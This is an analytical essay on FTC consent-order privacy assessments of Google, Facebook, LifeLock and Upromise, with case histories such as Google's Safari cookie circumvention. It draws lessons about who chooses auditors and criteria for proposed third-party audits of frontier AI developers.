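# What the record of mandated privacy assessments suggests about third-party AI audits

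## What a consent order is and what the assessor certifies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Since the early 2000s it has put companies that mishandled personal data under long settlements called consent orders. Many of these require the company to hire an outside firm to report, usually every two years, on its privacy or security program. Twitter, Google and Facebook all came under such orders in 2011 and 2012. The results are relevant to AI because lawmakers and researchers now propose outside audits for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone designing those audits has to decide who picks and pays the examiner and what standard the examiner applies, and the FTC made both decisions more than a decade ago.

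### How a company comes under order

The FTC's main instrument is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. A privacy policy that the company does not follow is a clear example. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), staff investigate, generally in private, and the commissioners may issue a complaint if they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. The company can contest the complaint before an administrative judge, or it can sign a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability, accepts a final order and gives up its right to judicial review. The FTC then takes public comments for thirty days before it decides whether to make the order final. The resulting consent order is a settlement that binds the company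 for a fixed term and exposes it to penalties if it breaks the terms.

Almost every company that faces an FTC privacy complaint settles. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog reviewed 154 of these complaints and found six without a settlement. As of 2014, only one case had produced a judicial opinion. They attribute this largely to money, since a first violation of Section 5 normally carries no fine and a company therefore gains little from an expensive defense. Settling also lets the company avoid admitting wrongdoing. Facebook expressly denied the FTC's allegations in its settlement, one of the reasons Commissioner Thomas Rosch gave for dissenting.

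The FTC can fine a company for a first offense only under particular statutes, such as the one on children's data. The first settlements with Facebook, Google and Twitter therefore brought no fines, as eCampus News' *How a lone grad student scooped the government* (2012) reported. Under the original act of 1914, businesses could ignore even the FTC's orders without penalty, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) recounts, but Congress later added penalties for violating them.

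Once an order is final, the company owes a civil penalty for each violation, and a federal court sets the amount. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012) on the Facebook order gives the maximum as $16,000 per violation. By 2018 it was $41,484, according to Gray (2018), *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, the closest public reading of the assessments. Gray, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society who had worked at the FTC, thinks the penalties deter less than people assume. A court must first decide whether the breach is a single act or a continuing failure, for which each day counts as a separate violation. A company that fails to get one vendor's signature on a privacy pledge has arguably committed only one violation. The FTC also gives up some control over penalty cases, because the Department of Justice normally litigates them.

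The twenty-year term began as a limit on the FTC. Before 1995, its administrative orders had no end date. The FTC, under chairman Robert Pitofsky, then decided that new orders would last twenty years and that, from January 2, 1996, existing orders would also expire after twenty years unless someone had alleged a violation. Solove and Hartzog counted twenty-year terms in 86 of the 154 privacy orders they examined. Facebook's order was due to end on July 27, 2032, but a new twenty-year term would begin if the government went to court over a breach.

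The FTC's default term of twenty years may change. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the term is out of step with other federal agencies. He has staff reviewing it, without a timetable. A lawyer who favors shorter terms argues in Bloomberg Law's *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* that most problems arise early in an order's term. Between January 2018 and May 2025, the FTC brought at least 21 actions against parties already under its consumer protection orders, 17 of them within the first ten years of the order. These figures would be stronger evidence with a count of how many orders were in their second decade at the time.

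### One assessment cycle

The FTC has few people for this work. In 2012, the division that handled most of its privacy cases had a staff of 50, according to eCampus News. The orders therefore assign routine checking to an outside firm, the assessor, and call its report an assessment.

Facebook's order shows how the arrangement worked before the FTC tightened its terms in 2019 and 2020. Part IV of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a written "comprehensive privacy program". The company had to put named employees in charge, identify foreseeable privacy risks, set up controls against them, test those controls and adjust the program based on the results. A control is a policy or procedure meant to reduce a stated risk, such as a privacy review before a product launches. Part V required the outside assessments.

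The cycle starts when the company chooses its assessor. Facebook had to find a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional" with at least three years' experience in privacy and data protection. The FTC's Associate Director for Enforcement could reject the choice but had to give detailed reasons in writing. Part V gave the FTC no similar power over the plan of work or the contract between the company and the assessor. Gray notes that these contracts are not public.

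The order required only "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession", which left the form of the engagement open. Google and Facebook, which both hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), chose attestation, in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether management's own statement is fairly made. That statement, called the management assertion, describes the program and its controls. Management also selects the criteria against which the assessor judges the controls. PwC wrote in its report on Facebook that "Facebook management developed the company-specific criteria (assertions)". Google's list of criteria had seven points.

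The assessor then tests the listed controls. PwC said its work at Google combined inquiry, observation, inspection and examination, using samples where appropriate. Inquiry means asking employees, observation means watching a procedure, and inspection means going through documents and records. These procedures can be less thorough than they sound. Gray points out that an "inquiry" may be an interview in which an employee repeats the management assertion, and that an "examination" may be a check that a privacy policy is online. She is reasoning from the profession's vocabulary and had not seen PwC's working papers. But the accountants' threshold for evidence is also low. An assessor needs only a "reasonable basis" for a conclusion, and a written policy is often enough, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019). A congressional staffer told MLex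 that assessors check whether new employees attend privacy training but not whether they then follow the rules.

The final step is the assessor's opinion, which covers a set reporting period. Facebook's first period was the first 180 days of the order, and each later one lasted two years. The assessor had sixty days after each period to finish the report. It had to list the controls and explain how they suited Facebook's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data, and how they met or exceeded the requirements of Part IV. The assessor also had to certify that the controls were working "with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information, and had done so throughout the period. Reasonable assurance is the accountants' standard of high but not absolute confidence, so a clean opinion does not rule out some failures.

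Facebook had ten days to send the first report to the FTC. It kept each later report until the FTC asked for it. Facebook also had to keep all the material behind each assessment for three years, so the FTC could have checked the evidence for any opinion it doubted.

### Assessment, audit and attestation

Officials and journalists have long used "audit" and "assessment" interchangeably. In 2017 the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, criticized FTC staff who did this, insisting that an assessment is not an audit.

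The IAPP (2018), an association of privacy professionals, published an explanation of the difference. In an audit, the examiner measures a company against criteria fixed beforehand. In an assessment, the examiner certifies that the company meets a standard which the company itself set. (Gray sorts the words differently, with attestation as a type of audit and audit as a type of assessment, but her complaint is the same.)

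She borrows an example about passwords from a security expert. An assessor checks whether the organization has a strong password policy and, if it does, reports that the control exists. An auditor tries to set up access with a weak password. If the system accepts it, the policy is not being enforced.

Who writes the criteria and how hard the examiner tests can vary independently, but the example combines them. An attestation could include the weak-password trial if management had listed "the system rejects weak passwords" among its controls. Gray acknowledges this when she writes that a sufficiently granular attestation "will look very much like an audit". The 2012 order let management decide how granular the attestation would be.

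Gray's main charge is that the assessments are circular. In her parody, management asserts that it has a reasonable privacy program, and the assessor certifies, on the basis of that assertion, that it has one. PwC's wording for Google was fairly close to this. It gave its opinion "based upon the Google Privacy Program" that management had attached to its assertion. Gray also quotes a comparison, which Gizmodo traces to the security expert Alec Muffett, to a high jumper who designs the bar, records its height, jumps over it and receives a certificate for doing so. The practical worry is that managers cannot list a control for a risk they have not noticed, and the FTC's privacy cases have mostly arisen from problems that a company overlooked or failed to disclose properly.

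The accountants' reply rests on professional rules that Gray quotes. Attestation is a recognized type of engagement under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and its international counterpart, so it fits the wording of the order. Management also cannot pick any criteria it likes. The AICPA's rule prohibits criteria that omit relevant factors that would alter the conclusion, and the international standard treats tailor-made criteria as unsuitable if they produce a report that misleads its intended users.

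This answers the crude version of the charge, since an assessor who follows the rules would have to reject criteria that almost any company could meet. The rules do less about omissions, because the first judgment on whether the criteria are suitable falls to the assessor, whom the company hired and who may share management's ignorance of what the list leaves out. Under the international standard, it is desirable for the intended users to confirm that tailor-made criteria serve their purposes. The FTC was the obvious user of these reports, but Part V contained no step at which it did so. The AICPA publishes a detailed set of privacy criteria but only recommends them, and Google and Facebook used customized lists instead. A company could even change its standard between assessments, as MLex found that Facebook had.

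### What the FTC said the assessments would do

The FTC described the arrangement to the public in much stronger terms. When it announced the Google settlement in 2011, it called for "regular, independent privacy audits for the next 20 years", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Twenty Year FTC “Privacy Audit” Intended To Punish, Make Example Of Google*. Google used a milder phrase in its blog post, "an independent review of our privacy procedures". In November 2011 Jim Kohm of the FTC's Enforcement Division said that the agency did not want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp their procedures". He expected an audit to take perhaps six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Maneesha Mithal, of the privacy division, said that a privacy audit would cover authorized access to data as well as unauthorized access such as hacking.

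David Vladeck, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, made the broadest promise. He told Leber (2012), in *The FTC's Privacy Cop Cracks Down*, that Google and Facebook would have to rebuild their businesses with privacy in mind, and that auditors would check that both companies were "actually meeting the commitments" in their privacy policies. That August the commissioners wrote that the final order required Facebook to "live up to its promises and submit to privacy audits". In a 2012 letter to a commenter from Human Rights First, the FTC called the assessments "an effective means to monitor Facebook’s compliance with the order" and said the auditor would have to certify that Facebook's controls "have adequately protected" users' information throughout each two-year period.

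Part V required less than that. In the letter, the FTC promised a certificate that the information had been safe. Under the order, the assessor certified only that controls gave reasonable assurance of safety, and the choice of attestation further limited this to controls that management had listed. Vladeck's version also went beyond Part V, which had no clause requiring the assessor to compare Facebook's conduct with its privacy policy.

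Solove and Hartzog, who relied on the text of the orders, called the process "exhaustive and demanding" and suggested that companies feared it, but Gray read the redacted reports and judged them "woefully inadequate". By 2019 Vladeck partly shared her view, telling MLex of the orders, "Now that we know what we know, we probably would write them differently."

### What the public can see

Gray had to work from redacted copies because the FTC releases the outside assessments only with heavy redactions. It publishes in full the compliance report that a company writes about itself at the start of an order. To get even the redacted assessments, Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had to file requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask federal agencies for their records. These requests cover only records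 that an agency holds, so they can't be used to get an assessment that the FTC never collected from the company.

Facebook cited trade secrets as its reason for secrecy. According to IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*, it gave the Associated Press a redacted copy of its first auditor's letter. Facebook said the missing part did not alter the findings, but readers could not check this.

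Gray doubts that the law requires such heavy redaction, though she does not attempt a full legal analysis and notes that nobody who sought the assessments had challenged the redactions in court. Accountants may mark an attestation report "restricted use", but in her view neither that label nor a confidentiality clause in the assessor's contract with the company stops the FTC from releasing it. Congress can already get the full text. The IAPP reported that by late 2018 two FTC commissioners had acknowledged the value of disclosing more, while Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter cautioned that the agency's enforcement work goes "far beyond what can be gleaned from an isolated assessment".

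## Google: a seven-point privacy program and the Safari case

### The Buzz order

Google was the first company that the FTC required to run a "comprehensive privacy program". The case began with Google Buzz, a social network that Google built into Gmail in February 2010, as Hogan Lovells' *FTC Announces Proposed Google Buzz Settlement* recounts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained to the FTC shortly after the launch. According to the FTC (2012), Google had told Gmail users that it would use their information only to provide email. In its privacy policy, Google also promised to ask for consent before using information for a new purpose. The FTC alleged that Google broke this promise by sharing subscribers' data through Buzz, as Goodwin's *FTC Settlement with Google Establishes New Norm for Privacy Enforcement* (2011) reports.

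The order took effect on October 28, 2011. It required the privacy program and the outside assessments, and it barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices, including users' control over the collection of their data. The order defined the protected data broadly, to include email addresses, contact lists, IP addresses and physical location.

### The seven points

PwC's first assessment, dated June 22, 2012, gave an opinion on seven statements about Google's program. Gray calls them "so vague or duplicative as to be meaningless". The table gives her summary of each statement and the evidence she says PwC accepted. She lists that evidence without tying each item to a statement, so the pairing is approximate. The last column draws on a later assessment, *Independent Assessor's Transmittal Letter on Google LLC's Privacy Program* (2022), which EY, another large accounting firm, signed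 in June 2018. It still has seven criteria, and the controls follow the same order.

| Point | What PwC confirmed in 2012 | Controls Google listed for 2016–2018 (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Google has a written, comprehensive privacy program | A written privacy policy, open to the public | None in the pages the FTC released |
| 2. Specific employees work on the program | Employees who focus on privacy risks | Published roles, an online organizational chart, a working group of experts |
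| 3. Google assesses privacy risks and tries to reduce them | A form for managers to fill in when a privacy issue arises | Periodic risk assessments, with results sent to privacy leaders |
| 4. Google has procedures for the risks it identified | Training for some employees; privacy settings for users | Design review before launch, code audits by privacy engineers, training within 90 days of hiring |
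| 5. Google monitors whether the program works | No example given | Periodic checks of key controls by Google's internal auditors |
| 6. Google has contracts with third parties that can protect privacy | Privacy clauses in contracts | Confidentiality terms where Google thinks them necessary, risk-based vendor reviews |
| 7. Google adjusts the program when its business changes | No example given | The risk assessments from point 3 and the internal checks from point 5, plus tracking of fixes |

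Three of the five controls under point 7 also appear under point 3 or 5, which supports Gray's complaint about duplication. But the seven points follow the FTC's order to Google almost clause by clause, and that order set out much the same elements as Part IV of Facebook's. Google rewrote each requirement as a statement that it had been met, so much of the vagueness came from the FTC.

A company can satisfy most of these points by showing that the required element exists. None of them covers how much data Google collects or whether its statements to users are true. PwC wrote that it was "not responsible for Google's interpretation of, or compliance with" privacy laws.

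### What the first readers found missing

Chris Hoofnagle, the privacy scholar who had requested the assessments, examined the reports on Google and the networking company TRENDnet in a 2016 article. He argued that policymakers wrongly believe assessments are as rigorous as formal audits, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments*. The redacted Google report was about 22 pages long, and Hoofnagle asked how a document that short could account for data handling across all of Google's product lines. The page count is weak evidence by itself, because a short report can rest on months of testing. EY's later report was 43 pages long and still used seven criteria written by Google.

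Gray notes that PwC described Google as a company with 30,000 employees and 70 offices in 40 countries, but sorted its user data into only three categories: log data, account data and a third that is redacted. She thinks the accountants' guidance calls for a separate assessment of each product line. A single standard for email, YouTube and self-driving cars has to be so abstract that, in her view, it "serves no useful function".

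She also found no sign of a data-flow map showing where the company obtains personal information, where it stores it and who receives it. Such maps are usually the core of a privacy audit, and without one an assessor can hardly tell whether data has ended up somewhere it shouldn't. One of her sources is a privacy audit checklist by Keith Enright, who later became Google's director of privacy legal matters. EY addressed its report to him in that role.

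The latest assessment available to Gray noted that Google had bought the phone maker Motorola but excluded Motorola's compliance for more than a year after the purchase. Some delay is understandable when a company absorbs a business of that size, but Google's users couldn't have learned of the gap from the FTC's description of regular audits.

Gray saw no resemblance between Google's custom criteria and the accountants' own privacy criteria, which come with sample controls. She thought the assessor should at least have worked through the traditional principles of fair information practice, such as notice, consent and limits on use, and justified leaving any of them out. As far as she could tell, PwC did not check whether users understood or agreed to what Google did with their data, and did not collect the privacy promises Google made outside its official policy, for example on a YouTube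 channel devoted to privacy. The FTC's next case against Google was based on a promise of that kind.

### The Safari case

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores on a visitor's computer. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the site's owner, often an advertising network, which can use it to follow the visitor from site to site. Apple's Safari browser blocked most third-party cookies by default. Google let people opt out of the tracking cookie from its DoubleClick advertising network, but told Safari users they did not need to. It said that Safari's default setting, if left unchanged, "effectively accomplishes the same thing".

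Google then got around the default. Safari made an exception when a user submitted a form to the third party. Code in Google's advertisements made the browser submit a hidden form automatically, according to a court opinion in the legal database CYRILLA that recounts the original research. Safari then accepted a temporary cookie from DoubleClick. The FTC explained that, because of how Safari worked, this cookie "opened the door to all cookies from the DoubleClick domain", including the tracking cookie that Google had said Safari would block.

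On February 17, 2012, Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, reported in *Safari Trackers* (Mayer, 2012) that he had found four advertising companies placing trackable cookies in Safari, and that two of them, Google and Vibrant Media, were intentionally circumventing the browser's block. In a follow-up post, Mayer (2012) wrote that Google did this for "social advertising", which meant recognizing its account holders on other companies' websites to personalize the ads there. According to Stanford CIS's *Big Google May Be Facing Bigger Fines*, the Wall Street Journal ran its own test and found that ads on 22 of the 100 most popular websites installed Google's tracking code on a computer, and ads on 23 installed it on an iPhone. The Journal reported that Google disabled the code after the newspaper contacted it. A Google spokesperson, quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Google Caught With Hand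 In Safari's Cookie Jar*, said that the Journal "mischaracterizes what happened and why".

A month earlier, Google had sent the FTC a report on its own compliance. In it, Google said it had gone to "exceptional lengths" to keep users informed, according to Benton's *Google tells FTC of progress on privacy*.

MLex and Stanford CIS both say that the FTC acted on the press report or the research behind it. The FTC never confirmed this, and Gray notes that ProPublica reporters tried to find out and failed. The FTC's announcement lists Gray as a staff contact, so she knew the case from the inside, but she also had a stake in how people judge the assessor that had cleared Google.

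In August 2012 Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for a violation of one of its orders. The complaint covered two misrepresentations: the statement to Safari users and Google's claim to belong to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose code requires members to disclose how they collect and use data. Google did not admit liability, and the commissioners approved the settlement 4–1, with Rosch again objecting to the inclusion of a denial. A federal court approved it on November 16. Hoofnagle doubts that sums of this size change much, and estimates that it would take a nine-figure fine to change a dominant platform's behavior.

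### What a redacted report can show

The tracking overlapped with PwC's first reporting period. EY's later period ended on April 25, 2018, and counting back in two-year steps puts the end of the first period at April 25, 2012, exactly 180 days after the order took effect. Mayer therefore published his findings about ten weeks before the period ended and four months before the date on PwC's report. The government filed its complaint about seven weeks after the report. When PwC concluded that Google "has implemented and maintains a comprehensive Privacy Program", it had no official finding against Google, but a national newspaper had already reported the allegation.

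Gray found no mention of Safari in the released text, but this is fairly weak evidence that PwC ignored the matter, because PwC may have discussed the cookies in text the FTC withheld. *EPIC FOIA Uncovers Google's Privacy Assessment for Consent Order Compliance* (2012) reports that the FTC withheld the procedures for assessing controls, the techniques for identifying risks and the types of data Google collects. NFOIC's *Google privacy audit leaves lingering questions* reports that the FTC also withheld parts of the findings on whether the controls worked. One page appears to be missing from EPIC's copy and is entirely blacked out in the FTC's.

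PwC's opinion is public, however, and it was clean. Either PwC examined the cookies and decided that they did not undermine its conclusion, which would be a failure of judgment, or its tests missed a privacy failure that was already in the news, which would be a failure of scope. An outsider can't tell from the released text which one occurred, or whether Google told PwC about the cookies. In 2012 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, fined Google for being less than forthright in an investigation of its Street View program, and Gray says an examination built on management's statements is arguably "wholly unsuitable" for such a company.

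### Whether the order asked for more

PwC can reasonably defend its clean opinion. The order required a program "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and one failure in one product does not prove that the design was unreasonable. The FTC charged Google with misrepresentation and did not allege that the program fell short. On paper, the clean opinion is therefore consistent with the record penalty.

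PwC's critics concede much of this. Gray writes that the order arguably did not require reasonable privacy protections. Hoofnagle makes a similar point in his book on the FTC. According to the review *Chris Jay Hoofnagle, Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy* (2016), he writes that Google could comply "substantially" and its program could "still be inadequate to protect privacy in a meaningful way".

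But the lack of a charge against the program is not strong evidence that the program was sound. The FTC would have had the burden of proof, and Gray sees no consensus on what "reasonable" means for privacy, whereas a false statement is much easier to prove. PwC's opinion also had to cover the whole period, and for part of it Google was bypassing a browser's privacy setting on many of the most popular websites. PwC might have had grounds to call that immaterial, but it would have needed to explain them. In Gray's view, leaving out a known or even suspected deviation can "crater the assessment's worthiness". The defense therefore justifies PwC's choice of criteria, which mirrored the order, better than it justifies PwC's silence about Safari, if it was silent.

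### Later assessments

EY's report for 2016 to 2018 answers some of Gray's suspicions about method. EY wrote that it did not rely on interviews alone. It asked several people about the same control, walked through procedures with the employees responsible and tested samples from the period. The released pages list 29 distinct controls, and a few could plausibly catch another problem like the one in the Safari case. For instance, privacy engineers audit code, and product managers confirm each year that privacy policies match current practice (although this is another statement by managers). Other entries are only distantly related to outcomes. For example, EY recorded that Google's privacy and security week in 2016 had 26 events and that a month-long version in 2017 had 50.

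The weakness in the criteria remained. EY found Google's criteria "complete to address the risks identified by Google's privacy risk assessment". This test is narrower than the accountants' rule against omitting relevant factors, because a risk Google had overlooked would not count as a gap. The review before launch was similarly limited to products "that Google defines as privacy-impacting".

The FTC released only the first 24 of the report's 43 pages, leaving out the test results and the opinion. Emails and letters obtained by EPIC (2022) show that Google contributed to the secrecy. When it sent the full report to the FTC in July 2018, it also attached a redacted version.

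According to the same records, Enright told the FTC in August 2019 that Google would keep EY as its assessor for the next cycle, adding, "I'm assuming this is uncontroversial". The following June, Google reported that EY had again found the controls effective throughout the period. Google had also asked EY to suggest improvements, which Google described as "outside the scope of the assessment report", and it volunteered a summary of them to the FTC. If Google had withheld the summary, the FTC would have received EY's clean opinion without the suggested improvements.

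During those two years, the FTC's own staff asked Google much more pointed questions. In October 2018 they asked about changes to the Chrome browser and cited a news article about users' complaints. In May 2019 they sent 19 questions about "Brand Accounts", which students could create from their school accounts. They asked whether Google had used the students' data to personalize ads and how much it had earned. Google later briefed the staff on how the problem had happened and what it had done to fix it. The correspondence does not establish that the problem violated the order, and EY may have considered it and thought it minor.

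In March 2020 the staff gave Google ten days to begin answering 22 questions about a COVID-19 screening website run by its sister company Verily. Verily had promised not to join users' health data to their Google accounts without permission. The staff asked what kept the health data separate from the accounts and whether anyone had tested for coding errors that would combine them. They also asked for the documents from any privacy review done before the launch. Google sent its final answers in April without further documents, and eight days later the staff wrote that they still wanted to see the documents.

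## LifeLock and Upromise: narrow scope and the certificate as a defense

The FTC did not challenge PwC's assessment when it penalized Google over Safari, but outside reports were in dispute in two later cases against smaller companies already under FTC orders. The commissioners disagreed about how much LifeLock's clean certificates proved, and the government accused Upromise of submitting assessments that barely covered the product they were supposed to assess.

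### The case against LifeLock

LifeLock sold protection against identity theft, so its customers trusted it with their Social Security, credit card and bank account numbers. In 2010 it settled FTC charges that it had falsely advertised this service. It had to pay $12 million for refunds, according to Benton Institute's *FTC Takes Action Against LifeLock for Alleged Violations of 2010 Order*. A federal court order required LifeLock to maintain a comprehensive information security program and to have a qualified outside professional assess it every two years.

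In July 2015 the FTC asked the court to hold LifeLock in contempt. It alleged that LifeLock had failed to maintain the security program from at least October 2012 through March 2014, and that during this time it had falsely advertised that it used the same safeguards as financial institutions. The remaining charges concerned record-keeping and a promise to alert customers "as soon as" LifeLock received any sign of identity theft. The inquiry followed a whistleblower's complaint. *More details on the FTC-LifeLock case*, a blog post by Dissent (2015), quotes a securities filing in which LifeLock describes meeting FTC staff in January 2014 to discuss the whistleblower's allegations. The FTC asked for documents two months later.

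LifeLock settled in December 2015 for $100 million, which the FTC (2015) called its largest monetary award in an order enforcement action. Up to $68 million of that could go to repaying customers in a class action over the same conduct. The FTC did not divide the sum among the charges, so an outsider can't tell how much was for weak security and how much for advertising.

### Ohlhausen's dissent and the majority's answer

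The commissioners approved the settlement 3–1. Ohlhausen (2015), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, objected that "reputable third parties" had certified LifeLock's compliance with PCI DSS, the major card brands' security standard for organizations that handle payment card data. LifeLock also had SOC reports, in which accountants report on a company's controls. One was a SOC II report, which, judging by Gray's classification, was probably the same type of attestation as the Google and Facebook assessments. Ohlhausen saw nothing in the record to show that the certifiers were unqualified, and no evidence that subscribers' data had been breached.

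Ohlhausen's dissent depended on the standard of proof. Because LifeLock's order came from a federal court, the FTC had to prove contempt by "clear and convincing" evidence. She cited a case in which a court had declined to find a violation because the expert witnesses disagreed. On this view, a certificate works like a favorable expert witness and can help the company even if it is wrong, as long as it is credible enough to leave a serious doubt. Her argument was narrower than Gray's summary of it, which is that the FTC should not fault a company's security if a third-party assessor approved it.

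She also thought that the FTC should not enforce standards that the text of an order doesn't spell out. A federal appeals court made a related objection in 2018, when it ruled against the FTC in a case about the medical laboratory LabMD. Adams's *From Reasonable to Particular* recounts that the court found the FTC had demanded an overhaul of LabMD's security with hardly any indication of how to carry it out. The FTC then wrote more specific orders. In the first case after the ruling, it required a company called Lightyear to test for vulnerabilities every four months. A company can't easily use a general certificate to show that it met a requirement like that, because compliance depends on whether it ran the tests.

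The three commissioners in the majority replied in the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2015) that certifications "alone will not suffice" if the FTC finds security failures that put consumers' information at risk. They called a PCI DSS certificate "an important consideration in, but by no means the end of" their analysis. Both sides claimed support from the FTC's settlement with the hotel company Wyndham eight days earlier. Ohlhausen said it showed that the FTC treats these certificates as important evidence of reasonable security. The majority pointed out that Wyndham's order required more than the certificate, including risk assessments and confirmation that the assessor was independent. According to the law blog Byte Back (2015), some commentators had taken the Wyndham settlement as deference to the card industry's standard, but LifeLock showed otherwise.

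The majority was right on the general point, because a certificate is evidence only about what its standard covers. PCI DSS covers card data, but LifeLock also held Social Security and bank account numbers. The absence of a known breach is also weak evidence of compliance, since the order required a sound program and a company can run a poor one for years before anyone exploits it. The certificates that Ohlhausen quotes in detail are from April to October 2014, after the alleged security failures ended, although she cites earlier filings with similar language.

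It is harder to say whether the FTC could have met the higher standard of proof. The majority's statement described no specific security failure, and the contempt motion was under seal.

### What the card-security auditor accepted

Some of the evidence became public after Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The FTC said it was withholding confidential business information and personal details, but the exhibits to the *Federal Trade Commission's Motion for Contempt Against LifeLock, Inc* show in some detail how LifeLock went about renewing its PCI DSS certificate in 2013.

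In September 2012, outside specialists ran a penetration test on LifeLock's website and member portal, trying to break in to find weaknesses. They reported twelve issues. LifeLock's summary lists seven as on hold for "system stability projects". One was that browsers could store sensitive data that members typed into certain fields. LifeLock's security director had requested a high-priority repair by November 6, 2012.

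By July 16, 2013, LifeLock's certificate had expired and the outside auditor was finishing his work on the new one. He asked for proof that LifeLock had repaired the issues or otherwise dealt with them, such as by formally deferring them. An internal email said that without such proof, a plan to address the issues would "suffice for the auditor today", and that someone whose name the FTC redacted, apparently the auditor, would "dance around it". In another email, someone asked for a screenshot of the ticket for the browser repair, because the auditor wanted evidence of repair efforts "whether done or not". A colleague replied that the ticket was still in a backlog, waiting for someone to set its priority.

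In October the same repair appeared on a list of vulnerabilities in software LifeLock was already using. A security employee wrote that the vulnerabilities "should have been remediated months ago". Her team hadn't known about the delay because someone had closed the original tickets when moving them elsewhere.

These emails are good evidence that a company could pass this audit without fixing known flaws. They are weaker evidence of contempt, because the FTC's lawyers chose them, LifeLock never had to answer them at a trial, and the account of what the auditor would accept comes from LifeLock's side. The browser flaw was also fairly minor by itself, and the card-security audit was separate from the assessments that the 2010 order required. Neither Ohlhausen nor the majority discussed what those assessments had found, which is strange in a dispute about outside reviews.

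The penetration testers, who were also outsiders, found the flaws by trying to get into the system, whereas the auditor was apparently willing to accept a record of plans. The FTC's staff later asked the kind of question that would have shown whether LifeLock had carried out those plans. In September 2014 they listed thirteen repair tickets and asked the company what it had done about each one, when, and who had done it.

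### Whether a clean report is a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets a stated condition. None of the FTC orders in these cases gave companies a safe harbor for a clean assessment, but Gray expects companies to argue that a certification prevents the FTC from contesting their compliance. LifeLock settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

Whether a certificate works as a defense depends partly on the type of order. Google, Facebook and Upromise were under administrative orders. Gray explains that in a penalty case over such an order, the government only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. A certificate that raises enough doubt to defeat a contempt motion might therefore fail as a defense for Google or Facebook. Ohlhausen's argument is strongest for companies under a court order, like LifeLock.

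The FTC's silence about an assessment is probably not a defense either. Under the doctrine of estoppel, a private party that accepts a report without objection may lose the right to dispute it later, but Gray notes that the doctrine does not apply to the government. She tentatively concludes that the FTC could accept an assessment and still bring a case within the five-year limit for civil penalties.

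The closest precedent she offers is a 1987 case against American Hospital Supply, which had notified the FTC that it had acquired firms making products its order prohibited. The court did not excuse the violation but treated the notice as a mitigating factor in setting the penalty. A company with a clean assessment could ask for similar treatment, but its position would be worse in one respect, because the FTC would have received a mistaken report of compliance rather than notice of the facts behind the violation.

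If a clean report gave a company full legal protection, the company would do best to hire the most lenient assessor it could find. But it would have little reason to pay for more than the minimum if the report had no legal value.

Gray describes some intermediate arrangements. An FTC order against the fundraising company Civic Development Group gave the company a limited presumption of good faith if it proved that it had maintained the required compliance program. The government could rebut that presumption. The federal sentencing guidelines reduce fines for organizations with effective compliance programs if they promptly report offenses and no senior managers took part. The sentencing model seems the better fit for assessments because it rewards a company for disclosing a problem. Gray argues that companies under FTC orders currently have a reason to keep quiet, since misuse of data often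 never comes to light.

### Upromise's missing toolbar

Upromise offered a free rewards program whose members earned cash back for college savings or student loans. According to Mondaq, the FTC alleged in 2012 that the company's TurboSaver toolbar had collected search terms, passwords and credit card information without disclosing the full extent of the collection. Upromise settled under an order that required it to tell consumers clearly, before they installed any similar "targeting tool," what the tool would collect, and to obtain outside assessments for any product that used one.

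In March 2013 Upromise began to distribute a new toolbar, RewardU, which Rakuten had created and operated. It recorded searches and other online activity in the background. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalty, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2017), to learn this a consumer had to click a link or scroll down two full screens to 633 words of small print, mostly in light gray on white. Upromise acknowledged that the assessment requirement covered RewardU.

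That November, Upromise sent the FTC an assessment by the security firm Fishnet. It was 133 pages long, mentioned RewardU once, and named the wrong supplier for it. A later Fishnet assessment named Rakuten and noted that its contract included three "specified criteria". Neither report described the toolbar's safeguards or explained how they protected its users. The government's March 2017 complaint called the assessments "impermissibly narrow in scope". Upromise agreed to pay $500,000 without admitting or denying the allegations.

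Upromise might have had two arguments in its defense. The first assessment was due to cover only the 180 days after Upromise received the order, which the FTC issued in March 2012. If the November 2013 report covered that period, RewardU may not yet have existed. The order's wording was also less precise than the complaint suggests. It required assessments "for any Covered Online Service", but then required the assessor to describe the safeguards Upromise had implemented and certify Upromise's security program, as if it covered the whole company. The timing argument would not have helped with the later assessment, though, and an assessor who had read the words "any Covered Online Service" would have had trouble explaining why the toolbar was missing.

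The FTC had the November 2013 report for more than two years while Upromise was still distributing RewardU. It is unclear from the complaint when the staff noticed that the report omitted the toolbar, but they could have found out by searching the document for its name. A search would have been enough because the order specified a type of product to assess. The government could charge the omission itself as a violation without first proving that the toolbar was insecure. Google's order covered a privacy program for the entire company, so a report that skipped a particular product was much harder to fault.

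### Who fixes the scope

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2017) requires Upromise to get the FTC's written approval of an assessment's "scope and design" in advance. Before offering another targeting tool, Upromise must also hire an FTC-approved specialist in website design to certify that the disclosures are clear and that consumers give express consent.

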